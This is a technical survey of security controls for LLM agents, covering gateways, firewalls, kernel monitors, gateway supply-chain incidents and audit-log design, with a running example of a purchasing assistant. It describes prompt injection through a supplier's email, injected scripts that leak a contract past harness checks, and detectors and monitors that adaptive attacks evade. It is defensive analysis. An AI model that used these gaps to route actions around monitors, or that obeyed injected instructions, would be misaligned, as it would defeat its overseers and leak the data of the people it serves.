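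That reduction matters for agents, which call a model many times per task. If each call has an independent 0.38% chance of being wrongly refused, a task with 20 calls has about a 7% chance of at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.9962^20). At 0.05%, the chance is about 1%. A gateway with a million requests a day would wrongly refuse 3,800 of them at the higher rate and 500 at the lower rate.

These results don't apply to the company assistant's main problem. Anthropic trained the classifiers to stop people from extracting dangerous knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons. A request to forward a contract doesn't involve such knowledge.

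Detectors made for prompt injection have done much worse against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, four of which were detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard, an academic system. Their adaptive search got past the first three more than 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time. Some of these products have probably improved since. Such a detector is still worth having against careless attacks, which are presumably common, as long as nothing important depends on it alone.

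Filtering can also slow responses. An input classifier can run while the model starts work, as long as the gateway holds back the reply until the classifier finishes. Output is harder to filter because users like to see a reply appear word by word. The gateway can hold the text until a classifier has read it, or pass it on immediately and cut it off later, after the user has seen the beginning. PayPal's gateway holds replies for an outside check only when an application's data-protection rules require one. Tool calls are easier to check because the harness needs the complete call before it can act, so the gateway can hold a call for half a second without interrupting the user's reading.

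### The generative application firewall

Companies already put web application firewalls in front of websites to block requests that match known attacks. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca et al., 2026) proposes an equivalent for LLM applications. All seven authors work for Neural Trust, a security vendor, so the paper is partly an argument for a type of product such vendors sell.

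The proposal gathers scattered filters into one enforcement point with five layers:

- The network layer limits request rates and blocks abusive addresses.
- The access layer checks identity and permissions, including which tools an agent may use.
- The syntactic layer checks formats, encodings and the structure of tool calls.
- The semantic layer looks for attacks that a single message reveals.
- The context layer looks for attacks spread over a conversation, in which each message seems harmless.

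The first three layers can mostly use fixed rules. The semantic layer relies on classifiers or patterns, and the context layer often needs another language model to read the history. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues call the context layer the main difficulty in the design. The comparison with a web firewall is also weakest here, because a second model that reads the attacker's text can be manipulated by it. They ask for "deterministic termination" of a bad reply, which describes how the connection closes, but the decision to close it may still depend on a learned model.

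A company could install the firewall in front of the application, between the application and its models and tools, or beside each service. A firewall in front of the company assistant would inspect the employee's question and the final answer, but not the supplier's email, which reaches the assistant through the mail tool. The firewall can catch indirect injection only if tool results pass through it.

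The proposed measure of delay has a similar gap. It runs from when the user submits a prompt until the model begins to answer, so it leaves out any time spent checking the answer.

The strongest argument for the proposal is that many teams write LLM applications in a hurry, and a central layer gives even the worst of these applications some protection. That is a good reason to have a gateway, but it doesn't show that the semantic and context layers would stop a determined attacker.

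### What the traffic doesn't show

Suppose the tool gateway receives a call to send the supplier a message with a quote attached. The address is in the vendor register and the credential is valid. Judging the call would require knowing that the quote came from a competitor, that the employee had asked only for a summary for a manager, and that the idea of sending the quote came from the supplier's own email. The harness has most of this information, but the tool call doesn't contain it.

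The harness could attach some of this information to the call, such as a label marking the message as drawing on untrusted text, or an identifier that links the call to the original request. The gateway could then apply rules like those that Palumbo and colleagues enforced in application code. These rules would depend on the harness labeling the call correctly, so they would help against an attacker who has steered the model but not one who controls the harness.

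A model gateway has more context, because the harness usually resends the whole conversation with each call. The gateway could in principle compare the proposed message with the employee's question. That comparison requires judging meaning, so the gateway would need a learned control, which would also read the injected text.

Some actions never cross a gateway. An agent that writes code can delete a file on its own machine with an ordinary command, and a tool running on that machine may exchange messages with the harness without using the network. The next section covers measuring the share of an agent's actions that this leaves unchecked.

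### What an attacker gets from a gateway

A compromised model gateway can expose more than a prompt injection in an email, which gives an attacker what one employee's assistant can reach. Through the gateway, the attacker can get the credentials for every model vendor and the prompts of every application, including those used by legal and finance. They could also switch off the filters or alter replies, for example by inserting a tool call that the model never proposed. Checks in the harness would still apply to that call, which is one reason to keep them when a gateway exists.

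LiteLLM's security incidents in 2026 show several ways an attacker can get into a gateway. The software stores an organisation's keys for AI vendors and issues its own "virtual" keys to applications. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month, so the number of incidents partly reflects how many people use and study the software.

In April, attackers exploited a flaw in how the gateway checked callers' keys. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the code put text from the caller directly into a database query, which is ordinary SQL injection. An attacker needed no account, only a specially written authorisation header, to read the gateway's database and possibly change it. LiteLLM released a fix on April 19, and Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports an attack 36 hours after a widely used database published the flaw.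 Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) quotes the security firm Sysdig, where Clark works, as saying the attacker went directly to the three tables that held the virtual keys, the vendor credentials and the gateway's configuration. SecurityWeek reports that Sysdig saw no further activity. The US government added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on May 8, with a deadline three days later, according to NIST (2026).

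On March 24, attackers also uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner the project used while building its software. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) advised anyone who had run the code to assume that every credential within its reach was exposed. Trend Micro found that the wider campaign reached LiteLLM through its developer tools and wasn't aimed at AI systems in particular.

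Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the firm Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. This figure isn't a count of compromised gateways, because many programs install LiteLLM as a library and never run it as a gateway. The gateway's official container image was also unaffected, since it pinned each package to an exact version.

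The October attack did reach the gateway's public container images. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's own analysis:

1. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental internal platform. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked that one.
2. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the project keeps its code.
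3. With the owner's access, the attacker stole similar tokens from two engineers.
4. LiteLLM had recently relaxed its release rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. On October 21, the attacker used one stolen token to start a malicious release and the other to approve it.

This version was on PyPI for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Automated builds can download a package many times, so the number of victims is probably smaller. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program there used LiteLLM. It also tried to read vendor credentials from gateway databases, though Help Net Security notes that this shows what the attackers wanted, not that they succeeded. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use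 at the victims' expense. Customers who got the software from LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

A gateway can also leak credentials without an attacker. In March, LiteLLM disclosed that when a custom guardrail returned the full request, the gateway could write the caller's authorisation header, including keys in plain text, to its logs. Anyone with access to those logs could then read and misuse the keys.

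The security firm Check Point found two more flaws, which LiteLLM has fixed. One let any user take over the gateway, even with read-only access. The other let a user redirect the gateway's requests to an outside server and capture the vendor keys sent with them. ITPro's report doesn't describe any attack that used these flaws.

Encrypting the stored credentials helps if an attacker copies only the database. But LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that the gateway encrypts them with its administrator key if the operator hasn't set a separate one. An attacker who obtains the administrator key can then open the administration page and decrypt the vendor credentials.

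PayPal fetches its secrets from a managed store when it needs them and gives application traffic short-lived credentials, so a stolen copy is useful for less time. An attacker who controls the running gateway could still use anything the gateway is allowed to fetch. Sasidharan and colleagues accept that centralising access concentrates risk, and conclude that the gateway needs to be protected as well as the most sensitive application it serves. The company in the example may therefore need to protect the gateway as closely as the payroll system, even if it installed the gateway only for the purchasing assistant.

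## Which of an agent's actions does each control check?

A control's own log has no entries for actions that bypassed the control. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, therefore compared controls' logs with events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to make requests to the kernel, known as system calls, to open a file, start another program or use the network.

Toyoda and colleagues first worked out which of 15 routes each kind of control should check in theory, then tested four of the routes with real products. A control in the kernel has by far the widest coverage in theory, but the only one they tested missed more than half of the actions.

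### Fifteen action paths

An action path is a route from the model's decision to an effect. The 15 paths fall into five rough groups:

- Calls to tool servers. The harness can send a call over HTTP, through a pipe to a tool server that runs as its child process, or over another local channel. A tool can also call a second tool server itself.
- Work inside the harness's own process. A tool may only compute something in memory, or it may open files and connections directly. Some harnesses also act on the model's text without any tool call, for example by applying an edit they find in a reply.
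- Other programs. The harness can start a program that finishes before the tool call ends, start one that keeps running afterwards, or hand a job to a scheduler that runs it later.
- Network connections that aren't tool calls. The harness or a program it started can contact an outside address directly, or go through a helper program on the same machine.
- Traffic between agents and servers. The harness can delegate work to another agent, or use a tool protocol for something besides a tool call, such as fetching a stored prompt. A tool server can also send a request back to the harness.

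If the company assistant reaches its mail and document search only through HTTP tool calls, it uses one of these paths. Adding a tool that runs Python scripts gives it several more.

The share of actions a control checks therefore can't be reliably inferred from the number of paths it checks. For example, a plain gateway that covers one path could check everything the first version of the assistant does. Toyoda and colleagues also drew up the list of paths with the help of two AI models, and another team might reasonably divide them differently.

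### What each position should check

The paper compares eight designs, from no control at all to a control in the kernel. For each path, Toyoda and colleagues ask whether an action has to cross a point where the control can make a decision. If it doesn't, the action either goes ahead unchecked or runs into something that blocks it regardless of policy, such as a network filter. Some results depend on how a team sets up the system. The counts for the 15 paths are:

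| Design | Checked | Blocked | Depends on setup | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
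| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Harness permissions check tools that work in memory, programs that finish within the tool call, and calls the harness sends to tool servers over any of the three channels. A kernel control could check everything except tools that work in memory, which make no system calls. It may miss scheduled jobs, though, because it can check them only if it covers whatever eventually runs them.

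Five paths escape every design below the kernel:

- files and connections that a tool opens directly from the harness's process
- traffic through a local helper program
- scheduled jobs
- programs that outlive their tool call
- requests from a tool server back to the harness.

The first of these results seems too broad. The paper's example of direct file operations is the tools that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses to read and edit files. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code applies its permission rules to those tools. Harness permissions can evidently cover part of that path, at least in some products.

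Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing products into the eight designs, mostly from documentation. The largest group is gateways, usually without any block on direct network access. LiteLLM's proxy and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can both run this way. Only one product, ActPlane, enforces policies in the kernel. Gateways have the narrowest coverage but are the most widely available kind of control, probably because they are much easier to install.

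### What the test measured

To get an independent record, Toyoda and colleagues used Tracee, a sensor built on eBPF. eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a program opening a file. It began as a way to filter network packets (*AgentSight*, 2025). A faulty program in the kernel could crash the machine, so before running each eBPF program, the kernel checks that it uses memory safely and can't run forever (Cui, Gu and colleagues, *Agent-Warden*, 2026).

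A test run had three main steps:

1. The test program started a harness with the control in place and tried one action that the policy had to deny. It continued only if the control refused the action and recorded the refusal.
2. It then replayed 15 fixed actions, without a language model, so that every run was the same.
3. It matched the control's records against Tracee's. If Tracee recorded an action's effect and the control had no decision for it, the control had missed the action.

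Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight were direct network traffic, program launches, file writes and access to credentials.

A plain gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct network access stopped both direct network actions, and putting local tool servers behind the gateway let it check the remaining tool calls. Controls in the harness checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. Adding Microsoft's gateway to the harness permissions still left those eight unchecked.

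ActPlane, by contrast, missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the eight other actions. The one it missed was a message sent by UDP, a network protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection. Toyoda and colleagues attribute this to a documented gap in the events ActPlane monitors.

According to the derived results, a kernel control checks tool calls over HTTP and through pipes, but ActPlane checked neither when tested on both. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the runs confirmed the derived results for every design, including the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues treat the 13 paths as an upper limit for the position, which a product reaches only if it monitors every relevant event. That is a fair way to describe a position, but it means no test of a single product could prove the figure wrong. A buyer should care more about what the product monitors.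 ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

The test covered four paths: HTTP tool calls, piped tool calls, direct operations by the harness and direct network connections. Results for the other 11 paths, including every result that depends on setup, come from reasoning alone. Of the five paths that escape every control below the kernel, the test covered only direct operations. Tools that work in memory would be difficult to add to the test because Tracee also runs in the kernel and has no event to record for them.

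The measured results seem stable. The plain gateway had the same counts with a second harness, and five of the eight designs had the same counts on two types of processor.

### Why check actions in the kernel at all?

A control on tool calls can judge an action only by the call's name and arguments. If the call starts a script, the script's effects may not appear in either. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for rules such as "run tests before committing" (saving a version of the code). They had an agent write 114 sequences of actions that each broke a rule. A third broke it directly with a tool call, a third through a script, and a third through a file that a harmless-looking command would run.

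ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three controls on tool calls (a language model, pattern matching and a system that tracks information flow) detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 permitted sequences, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three. Nearly all of ActPlane's wrong interventions came from rules that a language model had translated too broadly from plain English, not from the kernel program that enforced them.

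ActPlane can also track earlier events by attaching labels to processes and files, similar to the labels in the rules that Palumbo and colleagues tested. A rule can then forbid any process that has read a file of passwords from contacting an outside address. According to *ContractWarden* (2026), older Linux mechanisms for restricting programs, such as seccomp and AppArmor, don't automatically express this kind of rule. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by only 1.9%.

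A rule in ActPlane can either block an operation before it happens or kill the program afterwards. Killing the program won't bring back data the operation has already sent out.

### What the kernel's record leaves out

A gateway's record of a tool call might contain the name of the document search and the words "late delivery penalty". The kernel's record of the same work might show that process 4121 opened a certain file, but it doesn't show which tool call or user request led to that. Tracee's records also include programs unrelated to the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a file write produces the same system call whether it follows from sound reasoning or from a poisoned memory.

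Even knowing that a program opened a file can be misleading. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind that runs each command an agent proposes in a temporary sandbox, traces its system calls, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. The paper gives the example of `grep`, which searches files for text. If an agent searches the whole disk, `grep` opens secret files along with the rest, even if nothing in them matches. Tether can't tell from system calls whether the agent learned anything from those files, so it assumes that it did and blocks what the agent does next. Such reads caused 17 of the 74 false alarms in 1,590 harmless runs.

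Tether traces one command at a time, so it can connect each effect to a command. It stops tracing when the command ends, so it can't follow a program that keeps running in the background. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in its main test, but the test included only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues suggest blocking all access to background programs and databases until Tether can follow what happens there.

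Missing context can also keep an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the agent runs. Tool calls and scripts look alike there because both arrive as file and network operations. When the monitor refused everything its rules couldn't approve, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 82.7% without a defence.

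Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, recovered the loss by postponing doubtful decisions. In their example, a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a small program that will run at every commit. The file write looks the same whether the program is normal or malicious. Kairos holds the write back from the real files and lets the agent continue working on a copy. If the new program tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks it, and a language model that reviews the sequence can reject the original write as well. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos, and attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time, down from 47.0%. Kairos gets its wide coverage from fixed mechanisms, but its useful decisions depend partly on a learned control, the language model.

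Other researchers try to restore the missing context. AgentSight intercepts the agent's conversation with its model and matches it to kernel events by timing, arguments and which process started which. Cui and colleagues note that it then uses a language model to interpret the result, so the link between a request and an effect is partly an educated guess. AgentKernel instead evaluates a tool call's purpose first, then gives the kernel a list of the system calls that the tool and any program it starts may make. If that evaluation is wrong, the kernel will enforce the wrong list.

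### Does combining controls add coverage?

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls below the kernel gives them more information to inspect but doesn't add coverage, because five paths escape all of those designs. If the table is right, no combination of the designs can check those five paths, but a combination might still cover more of the other ten than a single design does.

The paper's table contains a counterexample to its conclusion. Harness permissions miss direct network connections, but a block on direct network access stops them. With harness permissions, the block and the gateway that the paper pairs with it, five of the 15 paths would be checked, one would be blocked, four would depend on setup and five would be missed. Harness permissions alone miss nine. The conclusion holds only if "coverage" excludes actions that a network filter blocks without consulting a policy,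 and a company that wants to keep its contract from leaking has little reason to exclude them.

The order in which a team adds controls also matters. A plain gateway alone is certain to check one path, and adding harness permissions raises that number to five. A team that already has harness permissions gains no such paths by adding a plain gateway, because the harness already checks the same tool calls.

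The row for harness permissions and a gateway also seems to contain a mistake. With a plain gateway alone, coverage of three paths depends on setup: a tool that calls a second tool server, delegation to another agent, and protocol messages other than tool calls. With harness permissions added, coverage of delegation still depends on setup, but the paper marks the other two paths as missed. Adding a check in the harness shouldn't stop the gateway from checking what it checked before.

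The test results support combining layers more strongly than the derived table does. The harness controls checked the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the harness controls missed. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, all but the UDP message, which the network block stopped in the gateway runs. However, Toyoda and colleagues didn't run all three together, and 15 actions is a very small sample.

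### One script, followed past each control

Suppose the company gives its assistant a tool that runs Python scripts on the harness's machine, to calculate penalties for late delivery. The supplier's email contains an injected instruction, and the model writes a script that calculates the penalty and sends the text of the contract to an outside address.

The permission filter in the document search has already done its job. The employee may read the contract, so the search returned it.

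The harness checks the call to the Python tool and runs the script, because the tool is on the permitted list and the employee's credentials are valid. The rule that limits outgoing mail to company addresses has no effect, because the script doesn't use the mail tool. Anthropic likewise warns Claude Code users that limiting the tool that fetches web pages doesn't limit network access if the agent can also run shell commands, and that a rule that keeps the file tools away from a file doesn't stop a Python script from opening it.

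The harness could also have a language model review the script. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews actions before they run. Sistla and colleagues found that it caught 91.6% of the attacks in their test but none of those hidden inside scripts, where the command didn't reveal what the script would do.

A gateway in front of the tools can't check the script's connection because it isn't a tool call. A gateway in front of the model receives the script's text in the model's reply, so a classifier there might flag the script.

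Blocking direct network access stops a script from connecting to any address that isn't on the list of permitted destinations, however the attacker has written the script. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's optional sandbox does this with a proxy outside the sandbox, and the limits also apply to every program that a command starts. By default, though, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it.

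A kernel control can also stop the connection, using a rule that bars programs started by the Python tool from contacting outside addresses. The control needs no information about the email or the employee's request. But if the script had sent the contract by UDP, ActPlane as tested would probably have missed the transfer.

The paper lists the script's launch and its network connection as separate paths. The harness checks the launch but not the connection. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its product checks every script the agent runs, even though the contract would still reach the attacker.

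### A checked action may still be wrongly allowed

In these results, "checked" means only that an action crossed a point where a control could decide about it. Toyoda and colleagues state that the decision may be wrong or the policy badly written. ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and denying one, which is too few actions to judge how well it enforces its policy.

A control can check every tool call and still block none of them. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, if a developer installs Microsoft's toolkit but forgets to load any policy files, it allows every action, and its dashboard can still describe the agent as "governed". The guardscope test would catch this mistake because it begins by requiring a denial.

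It wouldn't catch a policy that is too permissive, such as the rule that lets the company assistant send a competitor's quote to a supplier in the vendor register. The assistant sends that message through an HTTP tool call, the only path that all seven designs with a control are supposed to check.

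## What evidence does each control leave, and what does it prove?

Suppose the rule that lets the assistant write to registered suppliers has caused a leak. An employee in purchasing asked the assistant to summarize the late delivery for a manager. The assistant sent the summary to both the manager and the supplier, who now knows which penalties the company thinks it can claim. A week later, an investigator has to find out whether the employee asked the assistant to include the supplier, injected text steered the model, or someone changed the message in transit.

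Each component logs the part it handled. But whoever controls a component can usually edit its log, so an investigator also has to ask who controlled it.

### One leak in five records

The harness saved the model's output, which contains a proposed call to the mail tool with both addresses. Above the call, the model wrote that the supplier should get a copy so that both sides agree on the facts. If nobody has edited the file, it shows what the model proposed, but not that the message was sent. An attacker with no access to the file may still have influenced its contents, because the model wrote them after reading the supplier's email.

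The application's decision log has an entry for the same call, with the employee's identity, the recipients, the time and the rule that allowed it. If a policy engine made the decision, the entry can also include the version of the rules. The investigator knows from this that the check ran and that the rule was too broad. The entry doesn't include what the model had read, and anyone who controls the harness could have changed the entry.

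The retrieval log lists a search for late-delivery penalties and the contract clauses it returned. Those clauses could have reached the model, but the log can't show whether the model used them. It has no entry for the supplier's email, because the assistant fetched that with its mail tool. Whoever runs the index could edit this log. If the log contains only document names, someone who can edit the documents could also hide what the model read.

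The model gateway's log is the most useful one here because it contains the whole prompt, including the supplier's email with a paragraph asking for a copy of any internal summary. The tool gateway's log contains the message as the harness sent it, which matches what the model proposed. But either log may identify only the application, not the employee. The gateway's operator, or an attacker who has taken over the gateway, could have altered both the traffic and the log.

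The operating system's log shows that the harness connected to the mail server at 10:42 and sent a few kilobytes. The harness encrypts that connection, so the log doesn't include the recipient or the text. The log is mainly useful for cross-checking the decision log, as in guardscope. Normally, an attacker who has only steered the model can't edit the operating system's log, but the machine's administrator can.

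None of the five proves that the message arrived. The mail server's delivery log is better evidence of that, especially if a different team runs the server.

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

These records make injection the most likely explanation, but the model might have copied in the supplier without being told to. The model's sentence about agreeing on the facts doesn't settle which happened, because the model writes its reasoning like the rest of its output, from a prompt that includes the attacker's text. Some of GPT-Red's attacks passed off the attacker's plan as the model's own reasoning, and most successful attacks in the Gray Swan contest left no sign in the agent's reply.

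Asking the model for an explanation a week later is no more reliable, because it would read the transcript and write a plausible account, much as an outsider could. The original reasoning is still a useful lead, since it may refer to the paragraph that caused the problem, but the investigator needs to confirm it with other evidence.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

The investigator could also rerun the saved prompt. If the model copies in the supplier again, that supports the explanation, but a different result proves very little.

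A model scores every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then usually draws a token at random, using a pseudo-random number generator that repeats its draws if it starts from the same seed. The output is reproducible only if the model, context, decoding settings, generator state and numerical environment are all the same, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*.

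Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the decoder always take the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Outputs can still differ because the scores vary slightly, and a small difference can decide between two tokens with almost equal scores. The scores vary because computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions. Willison (2025) quotes a finding by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that changes in load, and therefore in batch size, are the main reason nearly all LLM services give varying outputs.

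In the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt on standard software produced 80 different completions, according to a summary titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 runs gave the same output, but the model ran about 61.5% slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In tests of 50 trials each, SGLang's normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs and its deterministic mode always gave one. The slowdown was mostly between 25% and 45%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a system that enforces identical outputs only for requests that need them, so the slowdown depends on the number of those requests.

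A company that runs its own model can therefore make its outputs reproducible if it accepts the overhead. A customer of a commercial service generally has less control. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's service with fixed seeds over thousands of completions and found that outputs diverged at only a small number of token positions. Differences this rare are less of a concern for a chatbot than for an agent, which can select a different recipient because of a single changed token.

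Changes to an agent's inputs are often a bigger obstacle to replaying a run than the arithmetic is. Hydari and Iqbal point out that retrieved documents, memory, the list of tools and live tool results can all change between runs. To replay the morning of the leak, the company would need saved copies of all of these, including the supplier's email if someone has since deleted it.

With the saved prompt, the investigator can do a more informative test by running the prompt 100 times with the suspicious paragraph and 100 times without it. If the assistant copied in the supplier in 60 of the runs with the paragraph and none of the runs without it, the paragraph would very probably be the cause. These runs measure what the model tends to do, so the investigator still needs the saved output to find out what it did at 10:42.

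### How a hash chain reveals a deleted entry

A hash function turns any text into a short value. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is entry *i*, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two texts. In a simplified example, each entry is a number and the chain starts at 10. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the entry and dividing by 97.

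| Entry | Action | Entry as a number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the contract | 21 | 51 |
| 2 | Read the supplier's mail | 34 | 90 |
| 3 | Send the summary to the supplier | 58 | 37 |
| 4 | Send the summary to the manager | 46 | 60 |

If someone deletes entry 3, a verifier goes straight from 90 to entry 4 and calculates 3 × 90 + 46 = 316, which leaves a remainder of 25. The log has 60 for entry 4, so someone has changed the log.

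But the person who deleted the entry could replace 60 with 25 and recompute every later hash, and the shorter chain would pass. To detect this, the company has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the log's operator can't change it, for example with an outside timestamping service. If that service received 60 at noon, a rewritten chain with 25 in that position won't match. An operator who deletes the entry and rewrites the chain before noon would still go undetected.

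Signed sequence numbers also help reveal deleted entries. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), the agent signs each call together with its number, so deleting entry 3 leaves a gap that nobody can close without the agent's key. Removing the last few entries leaves no gap, so it goes undetected unless someone knows how many entries there should be. The paper's claim that a chain verifies if and only if no tampering occurred therefore seems too strong.

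A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. If a script had sent the summary without going through the harness, the logged entries would still verify. The chain doesn't show that an entry is true, either. A compromised harness could log the manager's address, send the message to the supplier, and give the false entry a valid hash.

### Signed mandates

An intact log can prove that the code allowed the message, but not who decided that such messages were acceptable. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes to record that decision too. A mandate is a digitally signed file in which a named person or organisation authorises a particular agent to use certain tools, with limits on the arguments and an expiry date. Each permission lets a call run automatically, holds it until a person confirms it, or forbids it. An agent can pass a permission on to another agent only in the same or a narrower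 form.

A proxy in front of the company's MCP tools checks every call against the mandate, using fixed rules and no language model. For each call, it logs which mandate it checked and the result of each condition. The proxy links the log entries in a hash chain and regularly has an outside service timestamp a summary of them.

If the head of purchasing had signed a mandate letting the assistant write to any registered supplier automatically, the log would prove that the leaked message was within the assistant's authority and that the head of purchasing had chosen not to require confirmation. That could resolve a dispute about responsibility, but it wouldn't have stopped the leak. Racioppi also acknowledges that it is not settled law that a mandate counts as a legal act of delegation.

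To verify that the log is complete, an auditor would also have to check that nothing can reach the tool servers except through the proxy. Racioppi therefore goes too far in writing that an auditor could verify completeness without trusting the operator. Racioppi also concedes that the operator could suppress entries before a timestamp.

Mandato was still under construction in August 2026, so there are no measurements of its overhead. The target in the test plan is for Mandato to delay 95% of automatic calls by at most 5% of the median time a tool takes to run.

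### Append-only event records

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026), a design for coding agents, makes the log the primary record rather than a by-product of the work, as it is in many systems. The agents can't write files. They submit structured proposals, and an ordinary program validates them, applies the changes and adds events to a log that it never edits. Anyone can replay the events from the beginning to rebuild the project's recorded state, then compare its hash with the stored one. The replay doesn't run the model again, so random variation in the model's output doesn't affect it.

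Dos Santos Filho estimates the overhead at 200 to 500 tokens per model call. Each event took less than a second to process. In a project where four agents worked for about 15 hours, the log contained 86 events and took up 15 KB.

The log is small partly because it omits some events. Dos Santos Filho reduced the event types from 15 in a first project to 5 in this one, and dropped file writes because a reader can infer them from the other events. That works for tracking progress, but an investigator needs to know which writes actually happened, and inference only shows which ones should have. The hash covers the rebuilt state rather than each entry, so someone could change a detail that doesn't affect the state without changing the hash.

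Whether a program logs an action before or after taking it also affects the evidence. Dos Santos Filho says to record an event before any irreversible effect, but the listed steps apply file changes before adding the events. A team can restore a changed file but can't recall a sent message. If the program logs a message before sending it and crashes in between, the log has an entry for a message that may never have gone out. If it sends the message first, the same crash leaves a sent message with no entry, which is worse for an investigator.

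### A gateway that can prove which route it took

A gateway's operator can alter a reply and also write the log of it. This is a practical concern: Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, cite a study of 428 LLM routers that found malicious code injected into tool calls. Their own gateway does its sensitive work in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer whose hardware isolates a program even from the machine's operator. The hardware also signs a measurement of the program, so a client can check which code is running. This check is known as remote attestation. A request then works as follows:

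1. The client checks the attestation and opens an encrypted connection to the isolated program. The rest of the gateway only forwards encrypted data.
2. The client sends the prompt with a contract, which lists the permitted providers and models and the failures that justify switching from one to another.
3. The program calls a provider that both the contract and the operator's policy allow.
4. It forwards the reply as it arrives and computes a hash of it.
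5. It signs a record of every attempt, the usage the provider reported, the charge and the hash of the complete reply. The client checks this against the contract and the reply it received.

For example, a contract might require provider A first and allow provider B only if A times out. A record that shows only a successful call to B would fail the check, even though B is on the list.

In the leak, such a record would show that the provider's reply already contained the proposed message to the supplier, so the gateway's operator hadn't inserted it. It wouldn't show why the model proposed the message. It also wouldn't prove which model ran, because the provider could use a cheaper one under the same name. The operator could withhold the record, but the client would then know the request was unconfirmed.

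The measured overhead is small. With one request at a time, the protection added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile delay of an ordinary gateway. Peak capacity fell from 13,500 to 10,650 requests per second, and 95% of the records were at most 1,748 bytes. However, Wang and Tian ran these tests on one Apple computer without the isolating hardware, so the figures exclude that hardware's overhead. A prototype on Amazon's isolating hardware completed 30 live requests, but each contract allowed only one route, so switching between live providers remains untested.

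### Joining the records

To combine the logs, the investigator has to find the entries that belong to one request. Applications commonly create a random string called a trace identifier when a question arrives and pass it with every search, model call and tool call, so that each component can write it in its log. The logs can also record an identifier for each step and for the step that triggered it, which lets the investigator reconstruct the order even if the components' clocks disagree.

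ESAA uses such identifiers to track which agent took on and finished each task. In Wang and Tian's gateway, the signature also covers the session and the request, so nobody can present the record of one request as evidence about another.

The operating system's log normally has no trace identifier, so the investigator must match its entries by process and time. A compromised harness could also attach the wrong identifier, so each component should log both the identifier it received and the identity it verified.

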